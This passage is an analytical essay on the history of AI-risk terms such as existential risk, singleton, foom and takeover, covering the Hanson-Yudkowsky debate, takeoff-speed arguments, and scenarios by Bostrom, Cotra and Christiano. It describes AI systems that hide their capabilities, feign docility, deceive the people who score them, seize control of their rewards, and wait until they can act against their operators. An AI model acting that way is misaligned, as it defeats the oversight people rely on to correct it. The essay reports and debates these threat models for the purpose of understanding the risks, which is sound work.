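In 2013, Bostrom redefined an existential risk as one that threatens intelligent life from Earth with "premature extinction" or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), a critique of the field that grew up around the term, presents the versions of the definition side by side.

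The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down. The word "premature" excludes an extinction that comes as late as thermodynamics allows, since no one can plan to avoid it.

The addition of "desirable" matters more for AI. Bostrom had used the word in 2002 to describe shrieks, and in 2013 he moved it into the definition. He also replaced the four classes with a sequence built around "technological maturity", the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Humanity can die out before reaching maturity, fail to reach it because civilization collapses or stops advancing, reach it in an irredeemably flawed way, or reach it and then come to ruin before fulfilling its potential. Cases B and D would normally count as reaching maturity in a flawed way.

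In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord shortened the definition of an existential risk to one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The wording no longer includes extinction, but extinction remains one of the ways to destroy that potential, along with permanent dystopia and a collapse from which civilization never recovers. Ord deliberately left "potential" open because he wanted humanity to reduce the risks first and then work out what its potential is through a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion. His definition is easier to remember than either of Bostrom's, and easier to agree with, since people who want quite different futures can all support protecting "potential".

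### Global catastrophic risk

In 2008 Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which contains the chapter with Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms. Definitions of "global catastrophic risk" vary, but they tend to require a great loss of human life worldwide, such as 10%, according to Cremer and Kemp, and most include the Black Death. A pandemic that killed a billion people would qualify, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt.

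Cremer and Kemp write that every existential risk is also a global catastrophic risk. That is true of extinction, but a definition that counts deaths would leave out a future in which people live comfortably but have no power, because it could come about without anyone dying. Switching from "existential" to "global catastrophic" therefore includes pandemics and world wars but may exclude that future.

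They also think the boundary between the two terms is arbitrary. Forecasters struggle to predict a country's economic output one year ahead, so it is hard to see how anyone could know which catastrophes humanity would recover from over centuries. Bostrom's treatment of nuclear war supports their complaint. He counted an all-out war between the United States and Russia as an existential risk if nobody could be sure that humanity would survive it, but he excluded a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan. By his own test, he should have asked how sure anyone could be about that too. Ord takes the more moderate position that large catastrophes deserve some resources as "risk factors", because they can make an existential catastrophe more likely without directly causing one.

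### AI on the same list as nuclear war

"Friendly AI" had been a term for people who wanted to build such a system. The term "existential risk" grouped AI with dangers that governments and scientists already took seriously. In Bostrom's list of bangs, ordered roughly by probability, badly programmed superintelligence is two places below nuclear holocaust and one above a genetically engineered virus. The best-known public statement about AI in 2023 also grouped it with pandemics and nuclear war, but used the word "extinction".

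Calling AI an "existential risk" also made it possible to compare it with other dangers, which "unfriendly AI" didn't allow because the term applied only to AI. Hear This Idea reproduces Ord's subjective estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. He put unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals don't match human ones, at about 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, and an asteroid or comet at 1 in a million. He put the total risk at about 1 in 6. If these estimates are right, AI is about a hundred times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe in that period.

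Being listed with other existential risks seems to have helped AI risk be taken seriously. Cremer and Kemp note that the UN Secretary-General has used the phrase "existential risks" in a report, that Boris Johnson referred to Ord while he was Britain's prime minister, and that philanthropists have given hundreds of millions of dollars to institutions working on these risks. These examples show that the broader subject became respectable, but they don't show that the label caused the change in attitudes to AI, since AI was also improving during those years.

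Bostrom's 2002 paper does not read as if he wrote it to impress officials. He ranked the danger that we are living in a computer simulation, and that somebody will shut it down, just above badly programmed superintelligence. He admitted that this might seem frivolous beside nuclear war, but he kept it because he thought dropping it without a refutation would be dishonest.

Bostrom recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He didn't call for an end to AI development, and he put superintelligence among the technologies "especially worth promoting". He argued that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence sooner or later, and that having it early could help against other threats, nanotechnology above all. Putting all the dangers in one class let him weigh them against each other, and he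 came out in favour of building AI early. Yudkowsky had reached the same view on AI and nanotechnology, but they disagreed about force. Yudkowsky distrusted even review boards, while Bostrom argued that if dangerous nanotechnology were about to spread and a country refused to join in controlling it, other states might have to attack that country pre-emptively.

### Large stakes and small probabilities

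Bostrom wanted existential risk to be a dominant concern for anyone acting on behalf of humanity. His rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximize the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. The argument for giving existential risk so much weight uses expected value, the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability.

In a companion paper, "Astronomical Waste", which Bloom and colleagues quote, Bostrom argued that settling the galaxies late would lose only the lives people could have lived during the delay, while an existential catastrophe before settlement would lose all future lives in those galaxies. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one percent of a billion years is ten million. So, for a utilitarian who counts every life equally, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

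The same multiplication works with much smaller probabilities. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10 quadrillion future people, which assumes that humanity never leaves Earth. If a project cuts the chance of losing them all by one in a hundred million, its expected benefit is 100 million lives, which hardly any charity working on present-day problems could match.

The figure of one in a hundred million is the weak point of the calculation, because nobody can measure so small an effect. With stakes this large, even a carelessly invented number gives an impressive answer. The calculation also assumes that people who may never be born count as much as people already alive, which philosophers dispute. Cremer and Kemp worry that the method favours speculative dangers, because it is hard to rule out a mechanism that nobody has observed. They write that a field looking for one hazard able to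 kill everyone "will end up writing science fiction".

Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25%, so his case didn't rest on tiny probabilities. He mentioned 1% only to say that even this would deserve very serious attention. Ord's estimate for AI was 1 in 10. At odds like these, the danger to people already alive is reason enough to worry, without any theory about quadrillions of future lives.

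### Where genocide falls on the grid

Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods argue in *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory* (2021), that Bostrom set the threshold for existential risk so high that it excludes nearly all the mass suffering in history. In his scheme, genocide is only a "local" risk, and the world wars, the Black Death and AIDS don't count as existential. Bostrom called even the worst such catastrophes "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". In 2013 he printed a graph of world population and remarked that the Holocaust and two world wars barely show up on it. Schuster and Woods find "obvious callousness" in this way of looking at history.

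Bostrom wrote in 2002 that calling a risk endurable doesn't make it acceptable or minor, and that a disaster humanity survives may be terminal for the people it strikes. His grid puts genocide in the same "terminal" column as existential risk, one row up. The category of existential risk covers irreversible losses to the whole species and isn't meant to measure suffering, just as calling a disease incurable doesn't mean it hurts more than curable ones.

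This defence is incomplete because maxipok turns the grid from a way of sorting risks into a way of ranking them. Bostrom contrasted work on existential risk with "feel-good projects", and noted that a million dollars would transform research on existential risk but make little difference if spent on world peace. When funders use a category to decide where money goes, people whose catastrophes fall outside it have good reason to object to how it is defined.

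Schuster and Woods also argue that genocide meets Bostrom's definition after all, because its perpetrators try to change the human condition permanently by removing some ways of being human from the Earth. Whether this "drastically" curtails the potential of humanity as a whole is debatable, and hard to settle from the definition because Bostrom never says how much potential must be lost.

Schuster and Woods also criticize the claim that scholars neglected the subject. Bostrom reported in 2013 that a database search found 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. Schuster and Woods repeated the search in March 2020 and found 2,103 on dung beetles, 100 on human extinction and 7,166 on genocide. Some of the apparent neglect therefore came from the choice of search term. Bostrom could fairly reply that papers on genocide seldom deal with the death of the whole species.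 But genocide scholars may well know something about how people come to destroy one another, and Schuster and Woods think existential risk researchers have ignored them.

### Whose potential?

Cremer and Kemp accept that human extinction deserves study, but they object to the values built into the definition of existential risk. They trace those values to what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs: that enhanced posthuman lives could be far better than present ones, that the best future contains the greatest total of well-being, and that the distant future has overwhelming moral importance. They doubt that many people hold all three. In one survey of philosophers, fewer than a quarter were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and only some of those would want to maximize total well-being.

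Their best example is a future in which people live sustainably and fairly on Earth for a billion years without much new technology. Bostrom's 2013 scheme counts this future, which many people would call a success, as an existential catastrophe because humanity fails to reach technological maturity. It falls in the same broad category as a nuclear war that kills everyone next year.

Ord's version seems to avoid this, because he doesn't say what humanity's potential consists of. He wants humanity to make itself safe first and decide what its potential is afterwards. Cremer and Kemp reply that this only postpones the difficulty, because people can't protect something from destruction without some idea of what it is. They even prefer Bostrom's openness about his values, since readers can more easily discount values that an author has stated.

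They themselves consider a reasonable defence of Ord. Almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike would remove good options on nearly any view of the good, so people can act against such dangers now and argue about utopia later. This defence works well for case A but helps much less with cases B and D, where deciding whether anything has gone wrong requires deciding what makes a good future.

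Cremer and Kemp suggest that scientists study what might cause extinction or global catastrophe, while the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society become separate inquiries with far more public deliberation. The scientific work would become more precise, since researchers can agree on what counts as extinction. However, the risk assessment would leave out a dictatorship by AI in which people lived comfortably until the ethical inquiry was settled, and by then it might be too late to act.

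Cremer and Kemp also object that *The Precipice* recommends research on making advanced AI safe but doesn't recommend delaying or stopping its development, even though Ord rated AI the greatest existential risk of the century. They suspect a hidden assumption that the technology is either inevitable or worth the gamble. Bostrom had stated such an assumption openly in 2002, when he wrote that a ban on a technology with large commercial potential would probably fail.

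### From "existential" to "extinction"

According to Cremer and Kemp, journalists repeatedly report Ord's 1 in 6 as the chance of human extinction, although it also covers permanent collapse and dystopia. The mistake is easy to make because an existential threat, in ordinary English, is a threat to something's existence, and Bostrom himself used the phrase "human extinction scenarios and related hazards" in his subtitle. Even Schuster and Woods, who know the definition well, object at one point that an event could qualify as an existential catastrophe only if nobody was left to verify it, although crunches and most shrieks would leave many witnesses.

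Redefining the term as "extinction" would also cause problems. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* describes a "Problem of Good Extinction". If *Homo sapiens* gradually evolved into a better species over millions of years, it would no longer exist, but nothing terrible would have happened. A definition based on extinction would include this as a catastrophe and exclude a permanent dictatorship.

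Using "existential risk" to mean extinction can distort a forecast about AI. Suppose someone gives human extinction from AI a 2% chance, and gives other outcomes bad and permanent enough to count as existential a combined chance of 8%. That person can truthfully say that AI poses a 10% existential risk. A newspaper that reports this as a 10% chance of extinction gives five times the person's actual estimate and leaves out the outcomes that make up most of the risk.

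## Singleton and foom

Anyone in the 2000s who expected an unfriendly AI to cause an existential catastrophe had to explain how a faulty program in one laboratory could determine everyone's future. "Foom" described how fast such a program might outgrow its rivals, and "singleton" the position it would then hold.

### A world with one decision-maker

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) borrowed the word from set theory, where a singleton is a set with only one member. He used it for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the main features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A government that taxed the whole Earth but might fall to a revolution wouldn't qualify, and neither would a world government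 with independent space colonies within reach.

A journal published the note in 2006, but in a footnote Bostrom describes it as a write-up of informal remarks he published in 2002, though he doesn't say where. The term "singleton" is therefore roughly as old as his paper on existential risk.

Bostrom meant "singleton" neutrally. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligence that nobody else was strong enough to thwart. It would not need a ruler. Bostrom imagined a moral code whose followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders, which eventually gives the outsiders enough reason to join. If everyone came to follow the code, and it was strict enough to coordinate their actions, that would be a singleton too. A machine singleton might enforce a few background rules, much like Yudkowsky's Sysop, and otherwise go almost unnoticed.

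These arrangements can all solve global coordination problems. Countries in an arms race, for example, may all prefer to stop, but none can safely stop alone. Bostrom also worried about a race to colonize space that would use up the resources everyone was racing for, and about the kind of evolutionary competition he had called a whimper in 2002. A singleton could end a race by forbidding it, and could change which traits the competition rewards. So a good singleton might prevent an existential catastrophe.

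A bad singleton might be an existential catastrophe. Today a badly governed country can lose its people to emigration, fall behind its neighbours or copy their institutions, and in the worst case another state may invade it. A world with only one top-level agency would have none of these correctives. Bostrom added that surveillance and mind control might make a singleton stable forever.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. His historical evidence was the growth of political units from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organizations. That growth doesn't show that the units will merge into one, and he noted that cryptography might make centralized control harder.

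### The origin of "foom"

AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI risk, treats "foom" as more or less a synonym for "hard takeoff", a sudden transition to superintelligence. A gradual transition is a "soft takeoff". The site suggests the word "foom" imitates the noise a substance might make if it instantly expanded to a huge volume.

Some people use "foom" only for a hard takeoff that an AI brings about by improving itself. If human engineers made a discovery that turned a mediocre system into a superintelligence overnight, they would call that a hard takeoff but not a foom.

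The earliest documented use of "foom" seems to be in the title of a blog post, "AI Go Foom", in which the economist Robin Hanson summarized a view he disagreed with. The 2013 book that collects the debate dates the post 10 November 2008. A commenter who later searched for the word's origin dated the post 19 November, which fits better because it continues an argument that the book places after posts from 12 to 16 November. Hanson didn't explain the word, so his readers had probably seen it already, and an earlier use may turn up. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that an AI's growth would be either flat or "FOOM".

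### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky were writing on the same blog, and both expected AI to change the world substantially. Hanson summarized Yudkowsky's view as being that a single computer could go "in a few days" from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

In an argument that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky distinguishes a designer from what it designs. In his examples, the designer stays roughly the same while its products accumulate. Natural selection designed cats, which did not redesign it, and human brains produced science, which has hardly changed the brain. An AI that could rewrite its own code would end this separation, because each improvement would also improve the designer.

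He compared the usual situation to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow at constant speed, so that its distance from the start grows linearly. If the speed were instead proportional to the distance already covered, the distance would grow exponentially. Exponential growth alone isn't a foom, because it can be gradual, as when a quantity doubles every thirty years.

The claim that growth will be "flat or FOOM" also depends on a threshold. Suppose a program finds 100 improvements to itself, and each leads to an average of 0.5 more. It will find 50 more, then 25, and stall at a total of about 200. If each improvement instead leads to two others, the tenth round after the first brings 102,400, and the process continues until something else limits it. Yudkowsky thought that earlier self-improving programs had stalled because they were below the threshold. He didn't show where the threshold lay or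 how long a round would take.

Hanson expected a change as large as the arrival of farming or industry, spread across the whole economy. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critical reply to one of his later posts, quotes his forecast that sometime in the next few centuries the world economy will probably go through a transition lasting roughly a decade, after which it may double every few months or faster, compared with every fifteen years now. Most people would find this prediction extraordinary, so calling Hanson the sceptic in the debate can easily mislead readers into thinking he expected little to happen.

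Hanson denied that one small project could pull far ahead of everyone else. He imagined a company called UberTool, which plans to make tools that improve its other tools, keep the improvements to itself, and suddenly enter the wider market only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood early that computers could help people build better computers, and he had a skilled team working on that. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a big community of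 builders and users. Information also leaks, and he thought farming and industry had produced less lopsided winners than earlier transitions mainly because rivals could copy them.

Yudkowsky replied that an AI's output feeds back into its own design far more directly than the output of Engelbart's team did, because the team got better tools but kept the same brains.

Hanson tested Yudkowsky's theory against history in June 2008, months before he wrote about UberTool. If changes to the design process drive the great accelerations in growth, writing and science should explain the ones that came with farming and industry. But few early farmers could write, and what people wrote did little for farming. Yudkowsky answered that he had never meant to predict growth rates, which he thought a poor measure of how well a process designs things. Hanson pointed out that if such changes didn't reliably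 speed up growth in the past, history gives little reason to expect that the next one will.

AI has developed differently from what either man expected. Hanson thought the first human-level AIs would be copies of human brains, but *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the dispute and its sequel, says that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. Hanson attributed to Yudkowsky the view that programmers would write AI by hand, whereas modern systems learn most of what they can do from data.

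The two men also misunderstood each other over the word "unfriendly." Hanson had used it to describe an innovation that let one competitor dominate the rest. Yudkowsky objected that he never used the word that way, and that a mind more powerful than every other could be "quite Friendly" if it didn't go around killing people or telling them what to do. He treated dominance and bad goals as separate claims, and his argument depended on both.

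### Four steps to catastrophe

Taken together, the terms that Yudkowsky and Bostrom used in the 2000s give an argument with four steps.

1. Somebody builds an unfriendly AI, and it improves itself very quickly.
2. Its lead over everyone else becomes a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning an advantage large enough for its holder to dominate the world completely.
3. It uses the advantage to form a singleton.
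4. Because its goals are bad and nobody is left who can correct it, the result is an existential catastrophe.

"Unfriendly" and "foom" both belong to the first stage of this change in vocabulary, but they are independent. A friendly AI might foom, as Yudkowsky hoped, and an unfriendly one might improve so slowly that its makers noticed and switched it off.

Foom also supports the claim that an AI would gain a decisive advantage, but only if the rapid improvement happens in one place. If fifty AIs in fifty companies all improve at the same enormous rate, none gains an advantage over the others. Hanson objects to the assumption that foom would happen in one place, not to the speed of progress.

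A singleton doesn't follow from a decisive advantage either. Bostrom wrote that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology could use it to stop others from catching up. Whether it would do so depends on its goals. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to form a world government. That monopoly may not have been decisive, though, and an AI whose goals require a great deal of matter and energy might have fewer scruples. The argument depends on some such claim about the AI's goals, as in Yudkowsky's example of the machine that converts the Solar System into computing hardware.

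The neutrality of "singleton" matters in the final step. The term implies that the arrangement is permanent, because a singleton can prevent challenges to itself, but not that it is good or bad. The word "unfriendly" is needed to convey that it is bad. If the AI's goals are good, the same sequence ends in what Yudkowsky and his colleagues were trying to build.

The argument also contained a strategy. If one project will win everything within days, its programmers matter most, and they must have the right goals ready before they start because there would be no time for legislation. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* also connects takeoff speed to strategy. A sudden takeoff gives little warning and no chance to learn by trial and error, but a single careful team could do everything right without lobbying any government. Influence over governments and companies becomes more valuable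 if takeoff is gradual, because society has time to prepare and nobody is in charge.

That fits the Singularity Institute's plan to build a Friendly AI itself, but it doesn't show that the institute believed in foom because foom suited the plan. The belief could easily have led to the plan instead.

### What survives without foom

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) made the best-known later case against a sudden takeoff. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone would build a very powerful AI before anyone built an incredibly powerful one. The earlier AI would already have transformed the economy and warfare, so no single project would leap ahead of a world that was still ordinary.

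He defined a slow takeoff more precisely as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

The chimpanzee was the difficult example for Christiano. Chimp brains are built much like human brains, yet humans have reached the Moon and chimps can't get even a tenth of the way there. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimps for science or technology, so a small change could still greatly improve those abilities. AI companies do select for usefulness, so they would already have found the easy improvements.

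When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about this in an online chat, Yudkowsky granted that there is usually some precursor, but denied that it would matter. His example was the first nuclear pile, which was almost critical an hour before it became critical, but was still useless. He also doubted that economic output would rise much before a catastrophe, because regulators can delay products such as self-driving cars, but a catastrophe doesn't need their approval. He predicted that growth would stay at about 5% a year "and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

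His strongest point in that exchange concerns concealment and doesn't depend on foom. If an AI can hide from its operators 95% of what its actions mean, and expects them to shut it down when they catch it, it will do nothing suspicious. Once it can hide everything, it may act. Its behaviour could therefore change suddenly even if its ability to hide improved smoothly, and steady progress would give the operators much less warning than Christiano's argument suggests. The example assumes that the AI already has a goal its operators would forbid, which is the part of the early argument that the word "unfriendly" expressed.

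Yudkowsky's account of foom has also since come to depend less on AI improving itself. According to AISafety.info, he now thinks that ordinary improvements by human researchers may produce large enough leaps before self-improvement starts.

Without foom, bad goals and a singleton both remain possible. Bostrom's note lists several slow routes to a singleton, including the gradual growth of international institutions and a world war that frightens countries into uniting. An existential catastrophe doesn't require a singleton, since what he calls a whimper could come from competition among many AIs. But without foom, one laboratory's mistake would no longer decide everyone's fate within a few days. Someone who still expects catastrophe has to explain why governments and companies would fail to prevent it after years of visible change.

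*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well overall but is not unambiguously safer, because AI would already have made the world very strange by the time the worst dangers arrived.

### How slow is "slow"?

Christiano's "slow takeoff" would be moderate by the definitions in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which AI Impacts, a research project, lists alongside Christiano's test. Bostrom's slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, his moderate one months or years, and his fast one minutes to days. In Christiano's slow takeoff, the economy doubles in four years and then in one.

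A calculation in a comment, evidently by Christiano, on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* makes the point better than the definitions do. Suppose AI can substitute for human workers, human output holds steady at 1, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output had risen from almost nothing to 1, so the total had already gone from about 1 to 2, and a little ordinary growth completes the doubling. The takeoff barely counts as "slow". If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the total would have risen only about 12% in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would be "fast". In the same comment, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff in this sense from 30% to between 40% and 50%.

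Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, complained that the phrase makes people think superintelligence is far off. A "slow" takeoff could bring superintelligence sooner, because people use early AI to build later AI throughout, instead of applying AI to AI research only near the end. Raemon worried particularly about policymakers who were hearing the terms for the first time. A policymaker who is told to expect a slow takeoff may reasonably treat it as a low priority. Raemon proposed "smooth" and "sharp" as replacements, or a return to "soft" and "hard".

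*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who also considers "slow" a misnomer. He predicted about three years between AIs that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AIs that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI less than a year later. The post compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous.

### Why "intelligence explosion" came back

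"Foom" never spread beyond the community that argued about it, probably partly because it sounds like a noise and partly because its capitals made newcomers think it was an acronym. Silly names can survive, though, as "Big Bang" did. The astronomer Fred Hoyle coined it for a theory he rejected, and cosmologists now use it without embarrassment.

A more important obstacle is that anyone who says "foom" seems to be taking Yudkowsky's side in a particular quarrel, or at least talking about it. "Intelligence explosion" comes from I. J. Good's 1965 paper and has no such association outside the field. "Recursive self-improvement" describes a mechanism in plain but ugly words: a system improves itself, then uses its better abilities to improve itself further. Neither phrase specifies how long the process takes or how many organizations take part. AISafety.info reports that Christiano thinks an intelligence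 explosion "very likely" but predicts a slow takeoff, which would sound contradictory if he had to use the word "foom".

Companies also began trying to measure the mechanism. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Anthropic said that month that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, although its own models made the ratings. OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* to have reached an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still choose the research priorities. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent academic AI researchers, co-wrote a paper on the subject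 the same month with others including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

These statements don't describe a foom. People still direct the work, the change has taken months, and more than one company reports it, which is closer to what Hanson and Christiano expected. Yudkowsky could reply that his argument predicts modest results right up to the threshold. The companies' figures can't settle that, but they are why people who would never say "foom" to a legislator now need a term for the process.

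### The five cases

In case A, an AI kills everyone and carries on with its goals. If no rival is within reach, it is a singleton. The extinction may follow a foom, or decades in which people gave the AI factories and armies.

Case B, where an AI rules over comfortable people, is normally a singleton too, except in the version where a revolt succeeds after fifty years. Bostrom's definition requires the ability to prevent any threat, so the overthrown AI was never a singleton, even if it had looked like one. This makes the word hard to apply with confidence to any regime still in power.

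"Foom" is almost useless for describing case C, the gradual handover, and "singleton" may not apply either if the AI systems belong to competing companies and countries. But Bostrom allowed that a singleton could form by convergence. If all the systems came to pursue the same goals and coordinated well enough, case C could end with a single agency in charge, even though nobody had set one up.

Case D, in which a small group rules permanently through an obedient AI, was hard to describe as "unfriendly AI" but is easy to describe as a "singleton", because Bostrom's definition applies whether or not the decision-maker is human. A foom could also give such a group control of the world, provided that the AI still obeyed them at the end of it. "Singleton" doesn't imply that the outcome is bad, so someone who objects to case D has to explain separately what is wrong with it, and a supporter of the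 ruling group could describe it as a solution to the arms race.

The agent in case E damages several companies before its operators stop it, but it controls nothing at the highest level and hasn't improved itself. The operators have days to act, which is enough time. In the scenario that Hanson called "AI Go Foom", an AI that is less clever than its operators becomes one they can no longer stop within a few days.

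## AI takeover and disempowerment

An AI that its operators can no longer stop would still have to gain power over everyone else to decide their future, and the usual word for this is "takeover". Fiction depicted takeovers long before researchers used the term. lukeprog lists Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which robots kill every human but one, and the novel *Colossus* (1966), in which the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers until one of the machines takes control of the planet. In 1974 the engineer Julius Lukasiewicz wrote that an ultraintelligent machine might "take over and render the human race redundant", though he admitted that he was speculating.

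When Bostrom used "take-over" in a heading in 2002, he was imagining a takeover by an "upload", a human mind copied from a brain into a computer. The upload goes through an intelligence explosion while everyone else stays roughly as clever as before. If it is selfish, it can stop other people from uploading themselves, and the world then reflects one person's preferences. Bostrom doesn't have a machine "take over" until the next entry on his list, which describes a flawed superintelligence.

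Bostrom also warned of a "good-story bias". People find a robot war more plausible than they should because they have seen many films in which heroes drive off robot warriors, and hardly any in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning. When researchers wrote about "takeover", they were describing an outcome that everyone could picture, though mostly inaccurately.

### Bostrom's four phases

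In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom set out an "AI takeover scenario" in four phases.

1. Pre-criticality. Programmers build a "seed AI" that depends on them for its improvement, although it gradually does more of the work.
2. Recursive self-improvement. The AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are, and an intelligence explosion follows. It also becomes very good at strategy, hacking and persuasion.
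3. Covert preparation. The AI makes a plan, hides how capable it has become and pretends to be docile. If its makers have kept it off the internet, it may talk them into connecting it.
4. Overt implementation. The AI is now strong enough to act openly. It may attack people with weapons it has designed, or simply build over the places they live in.

Foom happens only in the second phase. The takeover becomes visible in the fourth, when the AI has already won, so even a sudden coup may be hard to date. The AI may not attack at all, because it has no need to fight if it is sure nobody can resist it.

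### Takeover from ordinary training

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, argued that an AI takeover could begin with an ordinary machine, not only with a special one like the machine in Bostrom's story. Her *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) defines an AI takeover as "a possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems" and follows a fictional company, Magma, as it trains a model called Alex.

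Magma gives Alex many kinds of tasks. People score the results, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. But the scorers make systematic mistakes, so honesty doesn't always earn the highest score. A model that understands how its training works will do best if it always appears safe and deceives the scorers when that earns a higher score. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".

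While Alex is in the laboratory, the harm is limited. Magma then releases many copies of Alex to do scientific research, and they change the world faster than people can follow. At some point Alex can get more reward by seizing control of the rewards than by pleasing the people who give them out. If Alex wants something other than reward, power is useful for that too. Magma might catch an early attempt and penalize it, but the penalty could teach Alex to wait for a better opportunity.

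Cotra concluded that a takeover is "more likely than not" if companies race to build the most powerful models they can, if the way they train those models is enough to produce AI that can advance science by itself, and if they take only basic and obvious precautions against takeover. She wanted to know what would happen without special effort to prevent a takeover, and didn't claim that companies would in fact be so reckless. Her estimate is therefore little guide to how likely a takeover is overall.

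Her colleague Holden Karnofsky preferred the verb "defeat". *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* likewise argues that disaster is likely by default if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough AI. "Defeat" still implies two sides, one of which loses, though it doesn't suggest a palace coup.

### Failure without a coup

Some writers already doubted that there would be anything like a coup. In his LessWrong post *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano described the stereotyped image of AI catastrophe as a powerful, malicious system that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He thought things would probably not go wrong this way, and told a two-part story instead.

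The slow failure arises because machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can measure over short periods, such as reducing reported crimes, and much less good at goals like preventing crime. An automated police force might begin by reducing crime and end by suppressing complaints. Investors might own shares in ever more profitable companies while advisers manipulate them into believing they have influence. For a while people could notice such problems and choose better measures, but later the system would become too complicated for them to correct. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". Bostrom had applied the word "whimper" to a posthuman civilization, whereas Christiano's scenario involves ordinary voters and shareholders.

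The sudden failure in *What failure looks like* comes from AI systems that seek influence. Training tries out a huge number of behaviors and keeps those that perform well. A system that wanted influence would perform well in order to gain it. Such systems would make themselves useful for years. Then, once people could no longer manage without them, a war or a serious cyberattack would cause many of them to fail at once. The failure could also happen without obvious destruction. Generals might give an order and discover that their automated army ignores it. Christiano wrote that "bloodless revolutions" of this kind could also happen through deception, or entirely within the law.

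In the comments under paulfchristiano's post, Carl Shulman, another researcher, complained that such language misleads people. The news site Vox had reported the slow scenario as a story about human irrelevance. Shulman pointed out that any effective army would by then be robotic, so AIs in conflict with humanity would have an unbeatable military force. Christiano partly agreed. He had meant "influence" to include control of the military, but he accepted that the word probably gave people the wrong idea. He had preferred it to "power" because it was more specific and less likely to start an argument about what power is. He also agreed that a robot takeover would follow the slow failure, perhaps within about a year.

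But he defended his emphasis on the earlier period. He argued that nobody can do anything once robot armies are killing everyone, so a sensible account should put the blame on the point at which people lost control. That is a good reason to write about the slow part, but the account should still mention the armies, because a reader who never hears of them can easily conclude that the worst outcome is a badly run economy.

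Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people reach the point of no return once they have delegated the world's work to something like 100 billion AI workers. They then have no other way of getting the work done, and the workers could stop anyone who tried to reverse the arrangement. Butler applied the same test to machinery in 1863, and it can be met without an uprising.

He still occasionally used the older word, as in the title of his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. He said in the talk that removing almost any one of the factors he was about to list would still leave some risk.

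### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, set out the worry about AI takeover as a series of premises that people could dispute one by one. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| What happens by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would let it do | 65% |
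| There are strong incentives to build such AI | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause something like $1 trillion of damage or more | 65% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

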